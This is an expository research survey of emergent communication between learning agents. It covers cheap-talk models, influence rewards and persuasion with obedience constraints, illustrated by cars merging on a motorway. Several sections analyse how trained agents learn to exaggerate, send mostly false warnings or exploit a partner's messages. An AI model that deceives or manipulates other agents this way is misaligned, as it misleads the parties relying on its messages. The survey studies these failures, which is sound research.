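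The new game was still a one-off encounter, so agents can learn to talk without repeated play and the threat of punishment. It is less clear how much they learned to reveal. Under the new rule, both agents must name the same division to get anything. A message that only helps them converge on one division would therefore raise both rewards, much as "I'm off to Eatery 2" helps Susan and Roberto, even if neither agent reveals its private values. The published results for the new game are rewards, which don't show whether the agents revealed their values or only coordinated on a division.

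The same imbalance can arise when cars merge. If a car on the main road keeps its speed whenever it receives no message, and the car on the ramp then always waits, the main-road car does well without communicating. Training it on its own reward would therefore give it no incentive to answer the ramp car's messages, however good the radio link.

### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

Experiments of this kind show what happened in particular training runs, but Calvano and colleagues proved results about the long run in a version of the Crawford–Sobel model where a Q-learner replaces the sender. There are K evenly spaced states from 0 to 1 and K messages. The sender usually sends the message with the highest estimated payoff, but with a small probability ε it experiments by sending a random one. The receiver does not learn. It knows the sender's current rule, including the experimentation,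 and answers with the average of the states that could have produced the message.

With b = 0, learning pushes the sender away from babbling and many other poor codes. Calvano and colleagues proved that the sender can settle only on codes in which each message covers an unbroken run of states, the middle state (0.5) has its own message, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one state.

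The second property comes from experimentation. The sender occasionally sends messages at random, equally often from every state, including messages it never uses on purpose. Such an unused message carries no information about the state, so the receiver answers with 0.5. That answer is exactly right when the state is 0.5, so the sender learns to use the message there.

Together, the three properties limit how bad the code can be. In the worst case, groups grow by one state at a time from the middle toward the ends. With 21 states, the groups on each side of the middle state contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 states, and the agents still get 98% of what full honesty would add over babbling. This minimum rises toward 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the final codes achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of that gain.

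These guarantees no longer hold when the sender's bias is larger than half the distance between neighbouring states, which is 0.025 for 21 states. Calvano and colleagues proved that the sender then cannot settle on any equilibrium, and since it can settle only on something close to one, its code must keep changing forever.

The proof relies on there being more messages than groups of states in an equilibrium with a bias. The sender might use several messages interchangeably for one group, but a small accidental difference between them grows as the sender learns to exploit it. Otherwise, some messages go unused, and the receiver answers them with 0.5. At b = 0.1, for example, the ramp car that needs a gap of 0.4 prefers to get 0.5 but gets 0.65 in the two-message equilibrium. It learns to send an unused message instead, and the equilibrium breaks down.

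In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared one or more stable messages. Below a cut-off, nearly every state had its own message at any one time, but the messages kept moving. In a given state, the sender learned to use the message of a slightly higher state, because a slightly higher action earned it more reward. The receiver then learned to lower its answer to that message, and the sender moved up in other states in turn. Eventually the sender abandoned the lowest message, the receiver began to treat it as noise and answer with 0.5, and the sender started using it in states near the middle. Calvano and colleagues compare this cycle to an escalator.

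On average, both agents earned more this way than in the model's best equilibrium, because a changing code with many fine distinctions gave the receiver more information than a stable code with two or three. Equilibria therefore predict this sender's behaviour poorly, and Garrido-Merchán also considers them an inadequate learning target in general-sum games.

The result depends heavily on the receiver always knowing what a message currently means, so that the sender's exaggerations never mislead it for long. Calvano and colleagues extended their proofs to a receiver that learns, if it learns much faster than the sender. They left open the case of a receiver that lags behind, but they suspect it would get less information and that the cycle might then collapse into babbling. A car would be such a receiver if it had learned from old data what ramp cars mean by "I can't brake in time" and the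 ramp cars had since changed how they used the message.

### When both sides learn

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated the same model with a Q-learner on each side. Their basic version has six states, six messages and eleven possible actions, and neither agent remembers earlier rounds. They ran it 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5.

Unlike Calvano's sender, these agents nearly always settled on an equilibrium. Their messages became less informative as the bias grew, but still carried information at every bias where an informative equilibrium exists. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one.

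At small biases, the learners communicated less than the best equilibrium allows. Neighbouring states are 0.2 apart in this version, so complete honesty is an equilibrium as long as the bias is below 0.1. But the learners were completely honest only when the bias was close to zero. As it rose, they settled into less and less informative equilibria, and by about 0.05 they had reached the one that is the best available above 0.1. An honest code can therefore be stable in theory but hard for learners to find or keep.

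Condorelli and Furlan also varied the size of the vocabulary. With nine messages instead of six, the agents communicated no better and learned more slowly, and the sender learned not to use the extra messages. With only three, they tended to reach the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. This supports Garrido-Merchán's claim that extra bandwidth does not make communication more precise when interests conflict, at least for agents that settle into stable behavior.

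Almost all the variations, including more or fewer states and different loss functions, gave similar results. In the one exception, low states were more likely than high ones, and the receiver did worse than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions to choose from, which let the sender steer it toward the one the sender preferred.

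The same model produces endless cycles in Calvano's simulations and stable codes in Condorelli and Furlan's, perhaps because their receivers treat unused messages differently. Calvano's receiver answers every unused message with 0.5, which tempts some senders to try one. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver has to learn its answer to each message, and its answers to the messages the sender had dropped gave the sender no reason to return to them. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has yet run the two designs with only that feature changed. The number of states does not explain the difference, because Calvano's proof rules out settling at any bias above 0.1 even with six states.

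Before the sender learns the state, both agents in the Crawford–Sobel model expect to do better with more communication, even though they disagree about the action. In the negotiation game, agent A did worse with communication. The results in the two games are consistent with Noukhovitch and colleagues' explanation of their own findings, which is that self-interested learners communicate when both expect to gain and stop when one does better without communicating.

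### Random choices help and hurt

Q-learners have to explore, so they sometimes choose an action at random to find out what it does. When an agent sends messages, each random choice is also a false message, and it affects how the receiver interprets the true ones.

Suppose Calvano's sender reports every state honestly, except that 20% of its messages are random, and the receiver knows this. When the receiver gets the message for state 0.1, it answers with 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. With no bias, the sender wants 0.1. It can get that answer by sending the message for state 0, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The sender therefore learns to exaggerate toward the nearest end of the range, even though the two agents want the same thing. Several states then share the message for that end, which makes the message vaguer.

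This explains why Calvano's sender never ended up fully honest in the simulations described above, even when it started out honest. It experimented often early in training and learned during that period to pool the extreme states. It kept pooling them even after its experiments had fallen to one in a thousand messages, too few to cause much trouble.

The results depend on how quickly early experimentation fades. When Calvano and colleagues reduced it very slowly with no bias (b = 0), the sender nearly always became fully honest. With a bias, slowing the reduction beyond some point steadily lowered the sender's payoff. A designer who does not know whether there is a bias therefore cannot choose a schedule that suits both cases. By contrast, Condorelli and Furlan found that with two learners, more exploration brought outcomes closer to the best equilibrium, with or without a bias.

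Exploration can also help agents out of a bad equilibrium in a social dilemma. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated 2,500 agents, each interacting with only a few neighbours. Before each encounter, an agent either sends a cooperative signal or stays silent. Each agent then decides whether to give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit, which makes the encounter a form of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent's strategy fixes whether it signals, what it does when the other signals, and what it does when the other is silent. Occasionally an agent copies a neighbour, usually one with a higher payoff, and with a small probability it picks a strategy at random instead.

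Cooperation was most common when about one update in a thousand was random. In a population of silent defectors, random changes occasionally produce agents that signal and cooperate only with others that signal. These agents earn more among themselves and spread. Agents that always cooperate then spread behind them, because the model slightly penalises the reasoning that conditional behaviour requires. This allows silent agents that defect against anyone who signals to spread, cooperation collapses, and the cycle begins again. Too little randomness leaves the population in defection for long periods between these waves, while too much breaks up the groups of cooperators before they can grow.

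The benefit of exploration disappeared in other settings. It added almost nothing when any agent could meet any other, and it reduced cooperation in networks with a few highly connected agents, where cooperation was already nearly complete without it. It also failed to help when cooperators had to give up too much. These agents copy their neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, so the result applies to reinforcement learners only by analogy. It does show that random behaviour both makes each message less reliable and lets a population try strategies that nobody is using, including ones in which a signal leads to cooperation.

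### Agents that have not trained together

Whenever both agents learned, the researchers tested them with partners from their own training. Noukhovitch and colleagues point out that a learned code has meaning only for the agents that learned it together, so two agents from separate training runs would have to guess at each other's messages.

In one experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a single prosocial agent A with a community of ten partners, half of them prosocial. Free messages carried information in only one version of this experiment, and in that version agent A ended up with a different code for each prosocial partner. The correlation between how often two partners used particular pairs of symbols was close to zero, ranging from about −0.23 to 0.27. Recognising its partners helped a self-interested agent, mainly because it could then tell which ones were generous.

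A car merging onto a motorway mostly encounters unfamiliar cars built by other companies, so a learned code is of little use if each pair needs its own training. Fixing the meaning of the symbols in advance, as a radio standard does, removes this problem but does not ensure that cars use them honestly. The Crawford–Sobel simulations provide some evidence about honesty, but only for one sender that knows a single number and one receiver with a known bias.

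These games also leave out what agents can learn by watching each other. In the circular game, Noukhovitch and colleagues let information pass only through the messages, so that any improvement had to come from the messages. Real agents also reveal information through their actions. When Cao's prosocial agents always had ten turns and no free messages, they reached 0.96 of the maximum if they could see each other's proposals and 0.85 if they could not. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents were learning to use proposals as signals. A ramp car that speeds up also shows the other car something about its plans, but unlike sending a free message, speeding up is risky, because it leaves the car less room to stop if the gap does not open.

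## Telling communication from manipulation

A ramp car's messages affect the merge only if they depend on something the ramp car knows or plans, and only if the car on the main road acts differently because of them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, by Lowe and colleagues, calls these conditions positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to its observations or actions, and positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour, compared with receiving no message. "Positive" means only that the effect exists, so a car that gives way because of a lie still shows positive listening.

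### Messages that look informative and change nothing

Lowe and colleagues found that most measures used at the time tested only for signalling. They built a version of their payoff-table games in which such measures mislead. Each agent had two, four or eight actions, and both agents could see both tables, which changed at random every round.

A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. It is zero if the message is unrelated to the action and rises as the message makes the action easier to predict. The trained agents reached 0.20, 0.51 and 0.54 in the three sizes of game, while agents that sent random symbols stayed below 0.02. When the researchers looked at individual pairs, they saw an agent clearly announcing its next action.

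They then trained new pairs in which a random symbol replaced every message before the other agent saw it. The original messages could not affect anything, but they were about as consistent as before. The table gives speaker consistency for each way of training the agents.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbol replaces each message | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
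| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The pattern came from the design of the network. The same layers fed both the action and message outputs, and training taught those layers to group situations by the action to take. The message output used these groupings, so its symbols correlated with the actions even when that output had learned nothing itself. With separate networks for actions and messages, the correlation almost disappeared.

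The receivers did not use the symbols. In the smallest game, the average reward was 1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. Lowe and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict an agent's next action. It did about as well without the message, because the payoff tables were already enough to predict the action.

### Changing the message to see what the receiver does

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication, or CIC. The tester freezes a game just before the receiver acts, feeds the receiver each possible message in turn and records how its action probabilities change. For one game, the score is

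CIC = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | m) · ln [p(a | m) / p(a)]

p(m) is the probability that the sender sends message m in this game, and p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver then takes action a. The last term, p(a), is the receiver's probability of taking action a averaged over all messages, weighted by p(m). The final score is the average over many games.

Suppose the ramp car sends "I can't brake in time" half the time and "I can brake" the other half. The main-road car yields with probability 0.9 after the warning and 0.1 after the other message, so it yields with probability 0.5 overall. Each message gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so the score, which is their average, is also about 0.37. The score would be 0 if the main-road car ignored the messages and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it always yielded after the warning and never after the other message.

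It is important to compare messages within a single game before averaging. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, counts how often each message and each receiver action occur together across all games, and it can miss a message's influence. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, a sender always announces its action truthfully, and the payoffs change every round. The receiver's best reply to "I will take action 1" is then action 1 in about half the games and action 2 in the rest, so the counts show no relation even though the receiver relies on every message.

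In games with random payoffs, CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The published scores start at the logarithm of the number of symbols instead of at zero, so only the distance from the minimum matters.

A higher reward with a channel than without one is also good evidence of communication. But if the tester switches off the channel after training, the agents may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages never contained anything useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend instead training a second set of agents from scratch without a channel.

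Experiments with language models show that receiving a message can have a large effect even when the message is about the wrong problem. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied small models that pass each other internal activations instead of text. They compared the real message with no message and with one that the same sender had produced for a different problem. On school maths problems, the real message lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point compared with no message. A message about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points, so using the real message gained back 5.2. On harder problems, the real message raised accuracy by 15 points, but a message about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3. These figures come from only 100 and 60 problems, respectively.

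Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found something similar when language models played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Messages made the models switch less often between actions. The researchers then replayed recorded games with the partner's latest message replaced by unrelated text. For one model, Falcon, the unrelated text reduced expected switching by 4.8 points and the real message by 4.4, so the two had about the same effect. For another, Qwen, the reductions were 7.4 and 12.9 points, so the content mattered as well. A test that compares a message only with silence would suggest that both models responded to the content. CIC compares messages with each other, so it is less prone to this error.

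### Paying the sender for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned a measure of this kind into a reward. At each step, the sender earns

c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the other agents j, and sⱼ is what agent j observes. The distribution p(aⱼ | m, sⱼ) gives agent j's action probabilities after the message m that the sender actually sent. To obtain p(aⱼ | sⱼ), the training program computes agent j's action probabilities after each message the sender might have sent and averages them, weighted by how likely each message was. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are by summing p ln(p/q) over all actions, where p and q are an action's probabilities under the two distributions.

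The part of the sender's network that chooses messages learns from αe + βc, where e is the sender's ordinary reward from the game, c is a bonus for influencing the receiver, and α and β are weights. The part that chooses actions learns from e alone. Averaged over many steps, c equals the mutual information between the sender's message and the receiver's action, so the sender is rewarded for a higher causal influence of communication (CIC).

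In the example of the two cars, the reward for either message is 0.37. If the ramp car sends the warning only one time in ten, the main-road car yields with an average probability of 0.18. The reward is then 1.24 for the warning and 0.03 for the other message, because the warning changes the main-road car's behaviour far more. Neither reward depends on whether the ramp car's brakes work.

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two social dilemmas with five agents, each of which earned 1 for every apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and it cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so picking too many too quickly destroys the supply. The table gives the five agents' combined reward at the end of training.

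| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards (an earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward for actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward for actions, each agent predicting the others | 392 | 588 |

Agents that earned influence rewards for their messages collected almost twice as much as ordinary agents in both games. They also learned faster than agents that had the same channel but learned what to send from their own rewards, and earned more than those agents for most of training. Agents rewarded for influencing others through their actions did slightly better in both games than those rewarded for influencing others through messages. In Cleanup, one agent rewarded for influence through actions learned to move only when it was chasing an apple, so others could tell from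 its movement that there was an apple outside their view.

Jaques and colleagues searched for the best weights. In Cleanup, the message policy did best with α = 0, so it learned from influence alone, with no reward for the apples its own agent collected. In Harvest, the best settings were α = 1 and β of about 4.8. Jaques and colleagues conclude that influence alone can be enough to train an effective message policy.

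These results are averages over five runs with the best settings found. Jaques and colleagues also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Four harvesters deplete the apples less than five do, so the combined reward in those runs was misleadingly high.

### Training agents to signal and to listen

Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the two conditions during training to help agents move beyond babbling. If one agent begins to use the channel, even crudely, the other has something to learn from.

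Their signalling bias rewards the sender for high mutual information between its message m and its history x,

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The messages should vary a lot overall but be predictable from what the sender has seen. Maximizing this directly worked badly, so the researchers set a target for H(m | x), typically about half of the largest possible entropy. Their listening bias rewards the receiver for the total difference between its action probabilities with messages and without them.

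In one task, the sender saw one handwritten digit and the receiver saw another, and the receiver had to name their sum. In another, Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find a treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had trouble finding it. The agents always shared the same reward. The table gives the share of 50 training runs in which they developed a useful code.

| Training aid | Sum of digits | Treasure Hunt |
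|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Bachrach and colleagues also gave the sender an influence reward like the one Jaques and colleagues used. It never produced a useful code in the 50 digit runs and made no significant difference in Treasure Hunt. They argue that, for a fixed receiver, the most influential way to send messages does not depend on what the sender sees, so the sender has no reason to send different messages for different digits and the receiver has no reason to pay attention. These findings do not contradict the earlier results from Cleanup and Harvest, where the tasks and networks were different, but they show that an influence reward does not reliably get agents out of babbling.

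They also tested the learned codes in Treasure Hunt by replacing the finder's messages with the symbol most closely associated with a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the collector then reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average instead of 101.

Bachrach and colleagues warn that both biases may be harmful outside shared-reward games. A sender that must signal may reveal something its opponent can use, and a receiver that must react to messages is easier to deceive. They suggest that the danger may be limited because the biases mainly serve to help agents start communicating.

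### Is influence always helpful?

Influence is a flawed reward, and a flawed measure of good communication, because harmful messages also have influence. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for causally affecting others, whether or not the effect benefits the agent or those it influences. In experiments with language models, Zhang and Emu found that messages could change a model's predictions a great deal without improving its answers. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), which tests whether messages between agents make their actions safer, isolates the effect of delivering a message and finds that it can be harmful or protective, depending on what the receiving agent needs to know.

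Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent's actions may influence others in a non-cooperative way, but they argue that messages do not have this problem. A receiver can ignore any message, and because its actions are trained only on its own reward, it will learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more. An influential message must therefore contain useful information.

As evidence, they report that agents whose actions responded more to messages also tended to earn more. Over 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits their argument, but agents that learned the game better might both respond more and earn more. The correlation also covers only the receivers' rewards.

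Even a receiver that responds perfectly can face messages that are mostly false. Suppose one ramp car in 200 really can't brake in time. The main-road car loses 100 if it doesn't yield to such a car, and it loses 1 whenever it yields to any car. The table compares three cases in which the main-road car always chooses what is best for it on average.

| Who sends the warning | How often the main-road car yields | Its average loss | Influence score |
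|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Never | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only cars that can't brake | 0.5% of merges | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Those cars and 40% of the others | 40% of merges | 0.40 | 0.67 |

In the last case, only about 1.2% of the warnings are true. Yielding is still the better choice, because ignoring them all would lose the receiver 1.2 per warning on average. Economists would say that the obedience constraint holds. Because the receiver can ignore the warnings, it does no worse than it would with no messages, but it loses 80 times as much as it would if the ramp cars were honest. The influence score is also more than 20 times higher than it would be with honest cars, so a ramp car trained on influence alone would get more reward by lying.

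The reply also depends on the receiver having learned to respond well. In one case in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, a learning receiver did worse than it would have by ignoring the messages. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would have lost its influence over time. They add that this may not hold for one-off encounters, and two cars at a merge usually meet only once.

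### When the receiver exploits the sender

The reply doesn't show whether messages help the sender, and Noukhovitch and colleagues found that messages can hurt the sender. In their circular game, where the two agents' targets lie b degrees apart, they replaced the symbols with continuous messages. The sender's network chose the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the message was a number drawn at random from it.

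These codes gave the two agents a lower total loss than the codes made of symbols. But at b = 120 and b = 150, the receiver in the best runs came close to hitting its own target every time, which left the sender with a loss of almost b, compared with 90 in silence. The receiver worked out the sender's target from the messages and used it against the sender.

Messages like these are useful to the receiver, so it has good reason to listen, and they would score high on a measure of influence. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore distinguish communication, which benefits both sides, from manipulation, in which one side dominates the other. They take this distinction from research on animal signals, where either the sender or the receiver can manipulate the other.

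A sender that learned well would have avoided manipulation by sending the same number every time. In these runs, the sender learned by trial and error, while the receiver could follow the exact gradient of its loss, and the sender apparently could not keep its target hidden. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender's network output the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance, the two agents' losses were much more even and manipulation was far rarer. They suspect that the original sender was hard to train. Some of the runs with symbols also showed manipulation. The experiment is weak evidence about how often receivers exploit senders, but it does show that a very informative code can leave the sender worse off.

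An influence reward would make this worse. It rewards the sender whenever the receiver acts on its messages, and with α = 0, as in the best Cleanup setting, the sender's own losses would not reduce its reward. Like a differentiable channel, an influence reward can make a sender informative by training it on something other than its own interests.

### Requiring both sides to gain

Noukhovitch and colleagues propose a test that requires both agents to do better with messages than without them. Researchers can add this condition to existing measures such as CIC. In the circular game, this means each agent's loss must be below 90 degrees, which rules out the runs at b = 120 and b = 150 in which the receiver hit its own target.

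The test is easier to pass when the agents' interests are closer. At b = 30, a receiver that always hits its own target leaves the sender with a loss of 30, far better than 90, so the sender gains from the messages even though the receiver gets everything it wants. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore also compare each agent's loss with b, the loss an agent takes when the other agent hits its own target exactly.

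Researchers also need a single number to choose among many training runs. They usually use the agents' total loss, which does not show how it is divided between them. Noukhovitch and colleagues propose using the sum of the two agents' squared losses instead. The table shows the effect at b = 120.

| Receiver's action | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Total loss | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
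| Halfway between the targets | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| On the receiver's own target | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |
| Random guess, no information | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |

The halfway point and the receiver's target have the same total loss, but the sum of squares is twice as high when the sender bears all of it. More generally, if the action lies x degrees from the sender's target on the short arc between the targets, the losses are x and b − x. Their squares add up to

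x² + (b − x)² = 2(x − b/2)² + b²/2

which is smallest when x = b/2, at the halfway point.

The test that both sides gain is still needed alongside the squared measure. At b = 120, the measure ranks exploiting the sender (14,400, where lower is better) ahead of no communication (16,200), although the sender loses 30 degrees more than it would with no messages. The ranking reverses only when b is above about 127. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and found that it could still select a run with manipulation, so they recommend checking each agent's loss as well.

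Squared losses also have to be in comparable units. Multiplying one agent's rewards by ten doesn't change its behavior, but it makes that agent's losses count a hundred times as much in the sum. The both-sides test avoids this because it compares each agent only with itself.

Jaques and colleagues found the same problem with total reward. When they trained agents on everyone's reward in Cleanup, at least one agent earned zero or negative reward in every run with a combined reward above 20. They therefore also multiplied the combined reward by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents earn the same. Agents with the influence reward still did best on this measure.

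The both-sides test depends on how well each agent does without messages. In the example of the weak brakes, the main-road car loses 0.40 when the ramp cars send mostly false warnings and 0.50 when they send none, so even these warnings pass the test. In the negotiation game, any message that leads to a fair division fails the test, because agent A does better without messages.

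## Commitment and payment as sources of credibility

A receiver that ignores unhelpful messages protects itself, but both sides then lose the benefit of any useful information the sender could have shared. Economists have studied two remedies. The sender can commit to a reporting rule before it learns what it will have to report, or one side can promise payments that depend on the outcome. Researchers have since tried both with learning agents.

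### The recommendation letter

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked how much a sender gains if it can commit in advance to a rule for what it will reveal. Their example has a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Dughmi, in *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*, recast this example with a professor and a recruiter, and that version is now a standard test for learning agents.

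One student in three is strong. The professor knows which students are strong, but the recruiter does not. The recruiter gets 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. The professor gets 1 for every hire, strong or weak.

If the letters are cheap talk, the professor gives every student whichever letter works best, so a good letter gives the recruiter no information about the student. Hiring a student at random gives the recruiter 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average. So in every equilibrium the recruiter hires nobody and both get 0, although honest letters would give each of them 1/3.

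Now suppose the professor can commit to a signalling scheme, a rule that sets the probability of each letter for each kind of student, and the recruiter knows the rule. The table shows the outcomes of four such rules when the recruiter makes its best reply.

| Students the professor recommends | Strong students among them | Professor's reward | Recruiter's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
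| The strong ones | All | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The strong ones and a quarter of the weak | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The strong ones and half of the weak | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |

In the last row, the recruiter neither gains nor loses by following the letters. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. The professor in Dughmi's example instead recommends just under half of the weak students, so the recruiter gains slightly by following the letters.

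No rule gives the professor more than 2/3. The recruiter hires after a letter only if at least half of the students who get that letter are strong. So if it hires a share h of all students, at least h/2 of all students must be strong. Only 1/3 are, so h cannot exceed 2/3. By the same reasoning, if 30% of defendants are guilty, a prosecutor can obtain convictions in up to 60% of cases, even though the judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

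In each row where the recruiter follows the letters, the two rewards add up to 2/3, so false recommendations only move reward from the recruiter to the professor. At the professor's optimum, the recruiter gets the same reward as it would with no letters, so this outcome fails the test that both sides gain from communicating.

A sender that can commit may still choose to be truthful. In the Crawford–Sobel model with squared losses, the sender's expected loss is lowest when the receiver knows the exact state, so the sender does best by committing to report it exactly. Dughmi notes that full disclosure is also best for the sender when its payoff always equals the receiver's, and that revealing nothing is best when the two payoffs always add up to zero.

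### When advice is worth following

The professor could write many different letters, but two are enough. If the recruiter would hire after each of several letters, it would also hire after a single letter that replaced them all. A sender therefore loses nothing by sending only recommended actions, provided the receiver does at least as well by following each recommendation as by doing something else. This is the obedience constraint. For every recommended action a and every alternative a′, it requires

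Σₛ P(s) φ(a | s) [r(s, a) − r(s, a′)] ≥ 0

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a | s) is the probability that the sender recommends a in that state, and r is the receiver's reward. Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones. For the recommendation to hire, the condition is

(1/3)(1 − 0) + (2/3)x(−1 − 0) ≥ 0

which holds if x is at most 1/2. The advice not to hire always satisfies the constraint, because only weak students get it. Finding the best scheme means maximizing the sender's expected reward under these constraints. Everything in the problem is linear in φ, so a standard linear programming solver can do it when there are few states.

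The constraint can be very loose. In the earlier example of the weak brakes, one ramp car in 200 really could not brake, and the main-road car lost 100 by ignoring such a car and 1 by yielding to any car. If a share x of the other ramp cars send the same warning, the main-road car does better by yielding as long as 0.005 × 99 ≥ 0.995x. Ramp cars that could commit to a scheme would therefore send false warnings in almost half of all merges.

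### Training a sender to persuade

This calculation assumes that both agents know the probabilities and that the sender keeps to its rule. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a sender that could learn to persuade without these assumptions. Their Markov signalling game repeats four steps.

1. The environment is in some state s. The sender sees all of it, and the receiver sees only a part, o.
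2. The sender draws a signal σ from its scheme φ(σ | s, o), which is a neural network.
3. The receiver draws an action a from its policy π(a | o, σ), which is another neural network.
4. Each agent gets its own reward, which depends on the state and the action but not on the signal. The environment then moves to its next state.

The sender can only send signals. Lin and colleagues expect ordinary training to fail because the signals are almost random early on, which pushes the agents into babbling. Signals that name an action make this worse, because the receiver can only obey or ignore them, and a sender that is still learning will often recommend the wrong action.

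To train the sender, they derive what they call the signalling gradient:

∇V ∝ E[ W(s, a) · (∇ log π(a | o, σ) + ∇ log φ(σ | s, o)) ]

V is the sender's expected return, W(s, a) is its expected return once the receiver has taken action a in state s, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the weights of the sender's network. The part with φ works by trial and error, making a signal more frequent if actions that are good for the sender followed it. The part with π uses the derivative through the receiver's network. It measures how a slightly different signal would have changed the probability of the receiver's action, and shifts the signal to make actions that are good for the sender more likely.

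Choosing between discrete symbols is not differentiable, so training uses a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. The gradient passes through the receiver much as it does in DIAL, but it is computed from the sender's return rather than the receiver's error.

Lin and colleagues argue that the ordinary method, which treats the signal as an action and leaves out the term with π, is biased. This is doubtful when the receiver stays fixed, because the sender then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, where the term with φ already gives the right direction on average. The extra term may still speed up learning, so the argument for including it depends on the experiments.

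Neither part makes the advice credible. Once a recruiter starts hiring after signal 1, both parts push the professor to send 1 for weak students too, until the signal means nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore add a version of the obedience constraint that works for any signal, not only for recommended actions. For every pair of signals σ and σ′, it requires

Σₛ d(s) φ(σ | s, o) Σₐ [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)] Wʲ(s, a) ≥ 0

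where d(s) is how often state s occurs under the current policies and Wʲ is the receiver's expected return. In the cases where the sender sends σ, the receiver must do at least as well with its usual response to σ as it would with its usual response to σ′. The sender can now describe the state instead of giving an order, and several signals can mean the same thing, which makes mistakes during learning less costly. Lin and colleagues prove that this change leaves the sender's best achievable result the same.

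During training, the program checks random pairs of signals and, when a pair violates the constraint, corrects the sender's weights with a strength λ that the researchers choose beforehand. The receiver learns only from its own reward.

The constraint allows babbling. If the receiver ignores the signals, π is the same for σ and σ′, so the left side is zero and the constraint holds. The constraint keeps the sender from losing the receiver's trust but does not create that trust. Lin and colleagues also suggest a stricter condition that rules out babbling by requiring the left side, summed over all pairs of signals, to exceed a margin ε.

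### What the trained senders did

Lin and colleagues compared five training methods on the recommendation letter problem, with at least 15 runs for each. The table lists the outcome each method reached and the theoretical rewards for that outcome.

| Training method | Outcome | Professor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
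| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Policy gradient with obedience constraints | Sender's optimum | just under 2/3 | just above 0 |
| Signalling gradient with obedience constraints | Sender's optimum | just under 2/3 | just above 0 |

The constraints, not the signalling gradient, made the difference in the recommendation letter experiment. Lin and colleagues expected this because one student's letter has no effect on the next student. DIAL produced honesty because it trains the sender to reduce the receiver's errors.

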